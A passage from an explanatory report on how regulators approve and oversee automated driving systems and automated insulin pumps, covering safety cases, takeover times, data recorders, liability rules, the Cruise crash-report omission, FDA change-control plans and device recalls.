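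The rules cover *automated driving systems*, which do all the driving under conditions the manufacturer specifies, such as motorways in dry weather or the streets of one city. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the car security software company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish two kinds of feature. The first needs a *fallback user*, who can stop paying attention to the road but has to take over when the car signals. If the fallback user does not respond, the car has to bring itself to a safe state, usually by stopping. The second kind needs no fallback user, so the car may have no steering wheel.

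WP.29's earlier and narrower UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, and since 2023 has allowed up to 130. The UN (2021) described it as the first regulatory step towards automated driving. The new rules apply on any kind of road and to buses and lorries as well as cars.

### What a manufacturer has to show

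Many vehicle regulations set a test and a pass mark, such as a maximum stopping distance from a given speed. No practical list of tests could cover everything that happens on a city street. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the drafting, Japan's representative told WP.29 that the new rules therefore rely more on the manufacturer's procedures, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests.

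The procedures form a *safety management system*, which auditors examine. It covers how the manufacturer identifies risks, assigns responsibility and controls changes for as long as the vehicles are in use. For each automated feature, the manufacturer also writes a safety case consisting of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, one claim might be that the car detects pedestrians at night early enough to stop. The argument would explain why the tested situations represent the streets where the car will drive, and the evidence would be the test results.

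These results must come from simulations, test tracks and public roads. A simulator can repeat a pedestrian's step off the kerb thousands of times with small changes in speed, light and distance, but this is useful only if the simulated cameras and radar behave like real ones. The manufacturer must therefore show that its simulator is credible. The rules also cover the qualifications of the people who run it, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American carmakers' association, considers far too prescriptive. Governments may also run their own tests, but they do not have to.

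After sale, the manufacturer must promptly notify the authorities of the most serious events, send further reports on those and on less serious ones soon afterwards, and report wider trends periodically. The Alliance thinks the reporting thresholds are too low. It points out that "medical attention" could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a minor knock to a sensor can leave an automated car needing a tow. It prefers the thresholds in the American crash-reporting order, although that order also requires companies to report crashes that leave an automated vehicle needing a tow.

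Crashes are rare, so regulators would also like measurements that warn of danger before anyone is hurt. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested some of these measurements on an American collection of recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Despite this good score, most of the alarms would still be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashing.

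Together, the safety case and controlled changes are meant to prevent the kind of failure that occurred at Boeing, which made MCAS more powerful without updating the stabiliser's safety assessment. They will work only if someone outside the project can find the weak points in the safety case. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, worries that safety cases in the United States could become "unreviewed self-attestations", and wants independent experts to check them. The Alliance replies that no government yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the rules call for. It adds that the rules require an independent review but do not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, and it wants manufacturers to be able to use their own staff. The lack of capacity is a real problem, but it is also why the FAA relied on Boeing's employees.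 Internal reviewers can find mistakes, but people outside the company should review safety cases too.

### A careful driver as the standard

An automated driving system has to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". This standard is more demanding than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Scottish Law Commission, which helped prepare Britain's law on automated vehicles, considered the same standard and two others: safer than the average driver, and as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault.

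Regulation No. 157 includes a model of how quickly a careful driver reacts. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger, 0.75 seconds to begin braking and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking. Full braking slows the car by about 7.6 metres per second every second. Suppose this driver is travelling at 60 kilometres an hour when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary one. The driver needs about 42 metres to stop. A computer that began braking after 0.3 seconds, with the same brakes, would need about 28 metres. If the stationary car is 35 metres away, the computer could avoid it, but a manufacturer whose system hit it could still argue that a careful human would have hit it too.

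A human benchmark may therefore be too low for the tasks machines do best and very hard to meet in other situations, such as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. The 2026 rules also require that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", which could partly make up for the benchmark where it is too low. The Alliance objects that no driving system can be guaranteed to meet this requirement, because sensors get dirty and other road users behave unpredictably.

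Guidance drafted in July 2026 leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the careful-driver standard. GlobalAutoRegs summarises two accepted approaches, comparing the system with a reference driver or assessing how it behaves. The guidance does not rank them, and it calls for manufacturers to allow for national differences. Consumer Reports and the Alliance, which disagree about much else, both complain that the standard has no objective measure. The Alliance suggests relying on the "absence of unreasonable risk" until researchers develop one, though that seems no easier to measure. Consumer Reports notes that unreasonable risk is already the American legal standard, and that the regulator mostly applies it when investigating defects in vehicles already on the road.

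### Software that changes after approval

Manufacturers normally train driving software on their own computers, test the new version and then send it to their cars. A separate regulation, No. 156, governs these updates, and the manufacturer has to keep its safety case valid for the new version. A car that kept learning from its own journeys would be harder to regulate. After a few months, two cars of the same model might respond differently to the same pedestrian, and the safety case would describe software that neither car still used. Matthias expected a responsibility gap in this situation.

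WP.29's experts have left part of this problem to a second phase of work, with draft amendments due by January 2029. Their plan for that phase includes "software parameter adaptation", a term broad enough to cover a car that adjusts its own settings in use. Until they settle the matter, a manufacturer would find it very hard to write a convincing safety case for software that can change in ways nobody has tested.

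The second phase will also deal with *end-to-end* systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. Japan told the experts that such systems respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but that investigators may be unable to reproduce a decision or find its cause. In the Tesla case, experts had separate systems to examine and still could not explain why the car failed to brake.

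The Netherlands has proposed that manufacturers adopt an AI management system covering their training data, testing and changes, so that authorities would not need to reapprove a model after every update. Repeated approvals would be slow and could delay safety improvements. But the proposal would leave manufacturers to judge which changes matter. European financial supervisors already worry about a similar problem at trading firms, which may make many small adjustments without noticing their combined effect.

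### How long drivers need to take over

A fallback user who has been reading or watching a film has to understand the traffic before they can drive safely. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published an experiment with 26 drivers in a motorway simulator. The car prompted them to take over when there was no emergency. The median time to take over was about 4.5 seconds when they had been monitoring the car and about 6 seconds when they had been reading a magazine. The slowest drivers took more than 20 seconds in both conditions.

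Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the automation. Drivers were quicker in urgent situations and slower when they had been holding a device such as a phone. But a faster response is not necessarily better. Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle, and those with 5 seconds acted sooner but generally drove worse. In another simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Similarly, the Lion Air captain pulled on the column within two seconds but did not recognise what MCAS was doing.

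Under Regulation No. 157, a car that signals the driver to take over must normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop on its own. It can stop sooner if it has a severe fault, and it must handle a sudden danger itself. The table compares the 10 seconds with the results of these experiments and shows how far a car travels at the regulation's maximum speed.

| Event | Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
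|---|---|---|
| Average takeover across 129 studies | 2.7 seconds | 98 metres |
| Median takeover after reading, with no emergency | 6 seconds | 217 metres |
| Earliest normal start of an automatic stop | 10 seconds | 361 metres |
| Slowest takeovers, with no emergency | More than 20 seconds | More than 720 metres |
| Steering becomes steady again | 35 to 40 seconds | 1,260 to 1,440 metres |

Ten seconds seems long enough for most people to take the wheel, but not for all of them to drive well. Most of the evidence comes from simulators, where participants expect to be asked to take over and cannot get hurt. Someone who has used a reliable system for months may be less prepared. The automatic stop is therefore essential, although stopping in a motorway lane is itself dangerous.

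Under the new rules, the car must check that a fallback user is available before it hands over control. Being available includes being awake and correctly seated, but the Alliance complains that the rules define neither term precisely. In the autumn of 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, proposed stricter provisions. The car would stop any film it was showing as soon as the handover began, strengthen its warnings if the person did not respond, and reduce its own control gradually. If there was too little time for a safe handover, the car would bring itself to a safe state instead of attempting one. The last proposal is the most important, because a late handover can make the fallback user responsible for a crash that nobody could have prevented by then.

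### What the recorder stores

Investigators need a record to establish who or what was driving. The new rules require a *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD) to keep one. This system differs from the crash recorder that many cars already have. Crash recorders, which UN Regulation No. 160 covers, store details such as speed, braking and seat-belt use, and usually save them when an airbag inflates or the car's speed changes by more than 8 kilometres an hour within 0.15 seconds.

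That trigger works for a collision with another car but can miss one with a pedestrian. If an 1,800-kilogram car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour hits a 70-kilogram person, the impact slows the car by only about 2 kilometres an hour. The crash recorder may save nothing unless the car has another trigger, such as the lifting of a bonnet designed to protect pedestrians.

| | Crash recorder (No. 160) | Recorder under No. 157 | DSSAD under the 2026 rules |
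|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a recording | A sharp change in speed, or a safety device such as an airbag | An event such as a change of control, an emergency manoeuvre or a collision | Similar events, with more detail for triggers such as collisions |
| What it stores | Speed, braking, seat belts and airbags | The type of event, the reason and the time | Time-stamped events, the vehicle's movements, sensor information and images |
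| Period covered | About 5 seconds before a crash and a fraction of a second after it | One entry for each event | For images, from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it |

The recorded events include switching the automated feature on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, and falling back to a safe state. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the experts left blank in the draft whether images were mandatory, and made them so only in April 2026. In February, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had submitted a proposal on how the recorder should handle "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). In the Tesla trial, the plaintiffs relied heavily on evidence that the car had detected the parked vehicle before hitting it, which speed and braking data alone could not have shown.

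Governments and manufacturers also disagreed about whether the ordinary crash recorder should take 10 measurements a second instead of 2. Regulators wanted the increase for reconstructing accidents, while manufacturers opposed it because of the work involved. The experts chose the higher rate in March 2026. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 14 metres between measurements at the lower rate and less than 3 metres at the higher one. At the lower rate, a record of the braking in the pedestrian example at the start could contain only one measurement.

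The experts have not decided whether the DSSAD should also record near-misses. These happen far more often than crashes, so they could reveal a dangerous fault before it hurts anyone. But they are hard to define, because a car that brakes sharply for a child may be working as it should. If the definition included every hard stop, the DSSAD would also record many images of people who did nothing wrong.

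The most heated dispute is about who may see the data. Under the 2026 guidance, the data should be readily available through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the manufacturer stores them in the car or elsewhere. Anyone at the controls should be able to see on the car's display when the automated feature was on, although data-protection law may restrict access to the exact times. The Alliance objects that the rules give access to "authorized entities" without defining them or the legal process they must follow, and that a display showing past locations could expose a driver's movements. It also fears that plaintiffs in American lawsuits could use a company's safety analyses as admissions against it.

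The privacy objection is reasonable, but a court order or the owner's consent could meet most of it. The fear of lawsuits is a weaker reason to limit access, since crash victims need the evidence to sue. A standard interface would have helped the Florida investigator who took a Tesla's computers to the manufacturer and got almost nothing from them. It would help much less if the only copy of the data were on the manufacturer's servers and the manufacturer could not find it.

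How long the data last also matters. Under Regulation No. 157, when the recorder is full, it overwrites its oldest entries first, and national law determines access. German law requires records of who was in control to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the vehicle was in an accident. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case began asking for the crash data four years after the crash.

### One set of requirements under two treaties

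Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members include the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan. Most members use type approval, under which the manufacturer applies to one country's authority. If that authority approves the vehicle, the other countries applying the regulation must accept the approval without repeating the tests. The approval covers the vehicle's design, but each country still decides whether and where such vehicles may drive without a human driver. The international carmakers' association therefore asked WP.29 to further harmonise the rules on use.

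The earliest likely date for Regulation No. 185 to take effect is the end of January 2027. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote in June, but the United Nations (2026) formally notified members of the draft only on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. Silence counts as agreement. Unless more than one-fifth of the members object, the regulation will be adopted and will enter into force when the six months end. A country that objects, or that gives notice that it does not intend to apply the regulation yet, is not bound by it.

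Mutual recognition saves work, but it makes every country depend on the authority that grants the approval. When Switzerland asked whether the requirements for an authority's expertise also applied to countries that only accept approvals, the United Kingdom replied that they applied only to countries that grant them. A country without its own specialists may therefore admit vehicles based on a safety case that it could not assess itself, much as Indonesia did with the 737 MAX. Manufacturers could also look for the most lenient authority. One proposal would require the same authority to approve a vehicle and certify the company's management system. Manufacturers' and suppliers' associations object that this could lead to two or three approvals of the same management system.

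Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to begin the process of adopting all or part of such a regulation into its own law. A member that decides it cannot do so must notify WP.29 and explain why. The requirements do not bind manufacturers in a country until that country adopts them.

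This leaves room for the United States to keep its system of self-certification. Federal vehicle standards must by law be objective, and the Alliance argues that a safety case cannot be. It also argues that NHTSA has no legal power to review a safety case before a vehicle is sold. It suggests covering safety cases in a separate documentation rule and letting NHTSA audit them later. So far, NHTSA has chosen the weaker option of updating its voluntary guidance. The update began in July 2026, may cover safety cases, and is open for comment until July 2027.

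Self-certification gets new technology onto the road sooner, and the manufacturer cannot use an official approval to deflect responsibility. But NHTSA may have to wait for crashes before it learns that a safety argument was wrong. Type approval gives the authority a chance to find the error before crashes happen, if it has the expertise. China, also a member of the 1998 treaty, told the experts that its national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

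### Who answers when nobody drives

The UN rules set requirements for vehicles but leave each country to decide who compensates a victim or faces prosecution. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised vehicle will have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually its manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for the car's driving while the automated feature is on. This protection continues during a request to take over and ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. If no one on board has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

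An earlier British law, from 2018, covers compensation. The insurer pays the victim of a crash that an automated vehicle caused while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Unlike the plaintiffs in the Tesla case, the victim does not have to prove a software defect. The government planned to start the full 2024 scheme in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet tested how it divides responsibility.

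In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, normally its owner, is strictly liable for harm from its operation, whether or not a person was driving. For automated vehicles, the law doubles the usual limit on this liability, to €10 million for deaths and injuries. Gasparinetti considers the German framework one of the most developed in the West. Since 2021, German law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas if a person called the technical supervisor can switch them off remotely and approve manoeuvres they propose. The supervisor does not have to watch each vehicle constantly. The job is more realistic than the one Tesla gave its drivers, because the vehicle must be able to reach a safe state without help.

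Some of China's rules on responsibility are local. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations make the owner or manager of a driverless vehicle pay when the vehicle is at fault, but let them recover the money from the manufacturer if its defect caused the crash. A national standard requiring data recorders in new automated vehicles took effect in January 2026, before Regulation No. 185 could enter into force.

The United States has no national law that identifies the responsible party. States regulate driving and most liability, while NHTSA looks for defects. California police could not ticket a driverless car for a traffic offence because it had no driver, but since July 2026 they have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance.

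NHTSA's main source of information is a crash-reporting order first issued in 2021. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current version, which requires named companies to report crashes in which the automation was on at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. They have five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist. For fully automated vehicles, less serious crashes go into monthly reports, usually only if the damage exceeds $1,000 or the automated vehicle hit something. The order also covers driver-assistance systems like Autopilot, but only for crashes serious enough for the five-day deadline.

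NHTSA declined to require reports of near-misses because of the extra work. It estimates that companies spend a combined 19,208 hours a year complying with the present order, about the working time of ten people. That is a small burden for such a large industry, so it seems reasonable to ask for more. Consumer Reports would first ask for the number of miles each system drives. Without that, nobody can tell whether a company with 20 crashes is more dangerous than one with five or just has more cars on the road.

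### What Cruise left out of its crash report

All these reports depend on the company describing what its recorders show. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, failed to do so after a crash on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked but hit her before stopping. The taxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The taxi drove on with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 11 kilometres an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

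The car's cameras and sensors recorded what happened, and Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They planned to show regulators a video in meetings that day instead of describing the events themselves. Internet problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive the regulators.

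Whatever the motive, the omission hid the dragging, which mattered most because it resulted from a software decision that every car in the fleet might have repeated. The first collision might have been unavoidable, since another driver had thrown the woman in front of the taxi. Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless cars in November to change how the software responded after a collision. The 2026 UN rules address the same danger by requiring a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it to move. A vehicle that cannot detect whether someone is trapped underneath it should wait, even though the Alliance, which objects to the requirement, is right that help may take a long time to arrive in many parts of the United States.

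California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise later settled with NHTSA for $1.5 million and with the state's Public Utilities Commission for $112,500. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. The payments totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer carry passengers without a driver in its main market. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

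Regulators had this power because Cruise needed their permission to operate in California. A company that had sold its cars to private owners would have had no such permit to lose. The British law makes it a crime for an authorised company to give false safety information or withhold required information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Prosecutors can also charge managers who took part.

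## Automated insulin pumps and approval of changing software

Vehicle regulators have postponed deciding how to approve software that keeps changing after sale. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical device software in advance, and several makers of automated insulin pumps use this option. People with diabetes use the pumps to get insulin, the hormone that lowers glucose in the blood. Too little insulin can lead within hours to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids, and too much can cause confusion, seizures and death.

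An automated insulin system has three parts. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, an algorithm predicts where the level is heading, and a pump worn on the body changes the flow of insulin. Much of the software is conventional, though some algorithms adapt to each user. With most systems, users still enter their meals and confirm the dose, so they check the few largest doses of the day while the system delivers the many small ones on its own.

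### How a pump chooses a dose

Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ algorithm normally aims to keep glucose between 112.5 and 160 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), according to a summary on the FDA's website. If it predicts that glucose will be at or below that range in 30 minutes, it reduces the background flow of insulin. If it predicts a level above 180, it can give an extra correction dose. It works out how much insulin would bring the user to 110 and gives 60% of that. It then waits at least an hour before giving another dose of this kind.

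Suppose the algorithm predicts 200 mg/dL for a user whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL for each unit of insulin, and no earlier dose is still working. The full correction would be (200 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.8 units, and the pump gives 60% of that, or 1.08 units. If the sensor is wrong and the user's glucose is really steady at 100, that dose will lower it to about 46, which is dangerous. The full dose would lower it to 10, which could be fatal. The pre-set limit reduces the effect of the sensor error but cannot detect it.

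Insulin cannot be removed from the body once it is delivered, but it works over several hours, and eating sugar counteracts it. Someone who is awake and notices the problem therefore has a long time to respond. Diabeloop, a French company, uses this in its DBLG2 phone app, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 (FDA, 2025). If the app predicts that glucose will fall too low even with the background insulin switched off, it asks the user to eat a calculated amount of carbohydrate. It sounds an alarm when glucose is below 55 mg/dL.

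If the app loses contact with the sensor or pump, the pump returns to a preprogrammed background rate. Medtronic's low-glucose function can suspend insulin for 30 minutes to two hours and then restarts it automatically, according to the company's summary for the FDA. Both fallbacks rely on decisions people made beforehand. They work well when data are missing, but a sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong numbers may not trigger them.

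### What the trials found

Researchers usually judge these systems by *time in range*, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Doctors generally advise most patients to aim for more than 70%. One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day.

In 2019 Sue Brown and colleagues tested Control-IQ against pumps that users adjusted themselves with the help of a sensor. In 2022 Mercedes Burnside and colleagues published a similar trial of an open-source algorithm, whose code anyone can read and change. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes that trial, which had participants from four sites in New Zealand. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* gives the results of a 2023 trial by Wadwa and colleagues in children under six. In 2025 Yogish Kudva and colleagues reported a trial in adults with type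 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds poorly to it.

| Trial | Participants | Length | Time in range, automated | Time in range, comparison | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, Control-IQ | 168 | 6 months | 71% | 59% | 11 points |
| Burnside and colleagues, open-source | 97 | 24 weeks | 71% | 55% | 14 points |
| Wadwa and colleagues, Control-IQ in young children | 102 | 13 weeks | 69% | 56% | 12 points |
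| Kudva and colleagues, Control-IQ+ in type 2 diabetes | 319 | 13 weeks | 64% | 52% | 14 points |

After adjustment for differences between the groups at the start, the gains are roughly two and a half to three and a half extra hours in range each day. This large benefit is consistent across ages, types of diabetes and software. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found an even larger gain of 22 points. That figure may be too optimistic, because the gain was smaller in Kudva's trial, which was by far the largest.

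Some systems work without users entering meals. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of one such system in 26 adults on dialysis, who spent 52.8% of the time in the target glucose range with automation and 37.7% with their usual treatment. One participant had a severe episode of low glucose during the automated period, but the algorithm was not running at the time.

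Trials of this size provide little evidence about rare failures. In Brown's trial, 112 people used Control-IQ for six months, or 56 years of use in total. None had severe low glucose, but that result is compatible with a true rate of about five episodes a year for every 100 users. Regulators need reports from ordinary use to find out more.

### Approving the parts separately

The FDA used to approve an automated insulin system as a single product, so adding a new sensor meant another review of the whole system. Between 2018 and 2019 it created separate categories for the sensor, the pump and the algorithm. In December 2019, Control-IQ became the first algorithm authorised on its own. Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019) quotes an official explaining that later algorithms could use the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that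 its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

This works only if each part meets requirements that the makers of the other parts can rely on. For example, more than 87% of an interoperable sensor's readings must be within 20% of a laboratory measurement. In the studies submitted to the FDA, the sensor must never show less than 70 mg/dL when the true value is above 180 mg/dL. An algorithm must record critical events and when they occurred. Medtronic's application also covered its contracts with sensor companies and which company would report problems after sale.

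Separate parts give patients more choice, but they make it harder to find the cause of a failure. If a sensor reads too low, the algorithm will withhold insulin and the pump will not deliver it, even though both are working as designed. JDRF's *Interoperable AID Liability Report* (2019), which a law firm wrote for the diabetes charity, concluded that the risk of lawsuits was in many ways the same as for systems sold as a unit. That may be true for manufacturers, but an injured patient may need evidence from three companies.

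How the FDA authorises a device also affects whether patients can sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Manufacturers generally do not get this protection through the less strict 510(k) process. The FDA first approved Medtronic's SmartGuard algorithm through premarket approval, as part of complete systems, and later cleared the same algorithm separately under 510(k). Patients injured by the same software could therefore have different rights depending on which product they used.

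### Approving changes in advance

A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer make specified changes to a device without applying to the FDA each time. Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve such plans in December 2022. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the changes, the methods for testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The guidance is for devices that use AI, but manufacturers can also have plans for conventional software.

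The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* sets out Medtronic's plan for adding new sensors and pumps to SmartGuard. A new sensor must first meet minimum standards that the FDA has accepted. Medtronic then runs the algorithm on *virtual patients*, computer models of how people's glucose responds to food and insulin. The simulated results must meet criteria based on earlier trials with real patients. Next, engineers connect the sensor to the software and test the combination. If it passes, Medtronic can add the sensor and tell users without filing another application. The company has already used the plan to test an Abbott sensor.

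Insulet wanted to lower the minimum glucose target available to users of its Omnipod 5 algorithm from 110 to 100 mg/dL. It had no plan covering this change, so it had to apply to the FDA. It supported the change with a simulated trial and also revised an alert. The FDA (2025) received the application on 10 June 2025 and cleared it on 3 December. Almost six months is a long time to wait for a setting that may help some users, but a lower target also leaves less room for error before glucose becomes dangerously low.

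Existing plans for insulin algorithms can be narrow. Tandem's covers only changes to the labelling when the FDA clears a pump for use with another type of insulin. Medtronic's covers connections to other devices and does not let the company freely rewrite the dosing rules. However, some algorithms change their own behaviour within the version the FDA has cleared. DBLG2 uses each patient's history to adjust its settings for meals, corrections and background insulin, so two phones running the same version may recommend different doses. The FDA cannot assess every set of learned values, so it has to assess the learning method and its limits.

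One objection to change plans is that the manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether its own product has passed. Boeing's employees had a similar role in aircraft certification, although the FDA sets the criteria for pumps beforehand. The tests can also miss conditions that the virtual patients don't simulate, such as an unusual illness or a new kind of sensor failure. Small losses could also accumulate. If each of five updates could reduce time in range by two points from the previous version, the last could be ten points worse than the original. Medtronic's plan reduces this risk by using the original clinical study results as a reference.

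Boris Babic and colleagues made the broader criticism in *Science* in 2019 that regulators should focus on monitoring risks continuously, because even an algorithm that never changes can perform worse when its patients or surroundings change. This seems right, but it supports combining plans with monitoring rather than rejecting the plans.

The main defence of the plans is that, without one, a manufacturer still decides for itself whether a change is significant enough to need a new application. A plan makes it commit to tests and pass marks before it knows the results. The manufacturer breaks the law if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety without applying for clearance, and the FDA can inspect its records. The plans would be more convincing if manufacturers had to publish their test results after each change, so that doctors and independent researchers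 could check them.

Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the FDA's final guidance differed little from its draft. The agency broadened the title from machine learning to AI, but the types of change it considered suitable remained much the same.

### When sensors and pumps fail

Many serious recalls of these systems have had little to do with the dosing calculation. The table lists five examples. Its figures count reports, which do not prove that the fault caused each injury.

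| Product and year | Problem | Injuries reported | Deaths reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem phone app, 2024 | Repeated crashes drained the pump's battery | 224 | 0 |
| Abbott FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors, 2025 | Readings lower than the true glucose level | 860 | 7 |
| Insulet Omnipod 5 pods, March 2026 | Torn tubing leaked insulin inside the pump | 18 | 0 |
| Several Insulet pods, May 2026 | Torn tubing leaked insulin outside the pump | 24 | 0 |
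| Tandem Mobi pumps, November 2026 | False blockage alarms stopped insulin | 1,248 | 0 |

On 24 November 2025, Abbott wrote to customers about its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors. It had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths by 14 November, according to the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 injuries and seven deaths by 7 January 2026. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that the problem affected about 3 million sensors. About 60 of the injuries known at that time, and none of the deaths, occurred in the United States.

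A user who sees a falsely low reading may eat unnecessarily or skip insulin. An automated pump connected to such a sensor may reduce insulin by itself, even while the user is asleep. Sensors are required never to show a low value when glucose is high, but this requirement applies to the sensors in the manufacturer's studies, so it could not prevent the problem. Abbott traced the problem to one production line. Certifying the design therefore has to be combined with checking the units that leave the factory.

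When a pod's tube is torn, the sensor correctly shows glucose rising and the algorithm orders more insulin, but some of that insulin also leaks. Insulet estimated that its second recall covered about 7 million pods, 60% of which had already been used or had expired. It found the fault through its own monitoring and warned that users might notice wet skin or the smell of insulin, but could also miss the leak.

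The Tandem Mobi recall raises the question of what a pump should do when it detects a fault. Stopping usually makes an automated car safer, but a patient with type 1 diabetes cannot safely go without insulin for long. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) explains that after a false blockage alarm, the Mobi stopped insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment. Stopping makes some sense, because continued pumping during a real blockage could build up pressure and later release too much insulin. But the design relied on users to wake up and respond, possibly several times in a night. Medtronic's low-glucose function restarts automatically, so it does not depend on a sleeping person to respond.

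### Reports and logs

American manufacturers normally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again, but only five working days if urgent action is necessary. Hospitals also have reporting duties, while patients and individual doctors can report voluntarily. Most pump problems happen at home, so the manufacturer may never hear of them. Patients may also blame themselves for eating a large meal when a leaking pump caused their high glucose.

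The number of reports is a poor guide to which product is most dangerous. Tandem reported about 50 times as many injuries in the Mobi recall as Insulet did in its second recall, but part of that difference could come from how long the products had been in use, how easily users noticed the fault, or what each company counted as an injury. A sudden increase in similar reports is still a useful warning. To calculate a rate, regulators would need to know how many people used the affected devices and for how long, much as Consumer Reports wants crash reports to include the miles driven.

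A log can help explain an individual report. The Omnipod 5 system stores up to 90 days of insulin history, and users can usually see their doses and glucose readings in an app or share them with a doctor. They generally cannot see the detailed technical records that explain why the algorithm chose a dose. FDA guidance issued in 2017 encourages manufacturers to share patients' own data on request but does not require it. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to much of the data those products generate.

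Access to a pump's log would not settle every case, because the log records how much insulin the pump tried to deliver. After a leak, it may show a normal dose that never reached the body. Investigators would also need to examine the pod, but users normally throw pods away after about three days. After an unexplained injury, keeping the pod and the sensor may be as important as saving the data.

### How Europe differs

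European law puts closed-loop systems in Class III, the highest-risk category of medical devices, whereas the FDA puts interoperable algorithms in Class II. In Europe the manufacturer applies to a *notified body*, an organisation authorised by a national government to assess products. The notified body audits the manufacturer's procedures and technical evidence, and generally has to approve significant software changes. No single European agency approves every insulin pump.

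The higher risk category has not always delayed patients' access to products. CamAPS FX, an insulin app developed at the University of Cambridge, received European certification in 2020 and FDA authorisation in 2024. But Europe has no equivalent of the FDA's numerical accuracy requirements for interoperable sensors. This gap matters more when an algorithm acts on a reading than when a person can compare the reading with how they feel.

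European manufacturers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died or their health has unexpectedly and seriously worsened. Both deadlines are shorter than the usual American one. However, the FDA publishes individual reports in a searchable database, while most European incident reports are not public. European patients and researchers therefore have less chance to find a pattern that the manufacturer has missed.

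### Systems that patients build themselves

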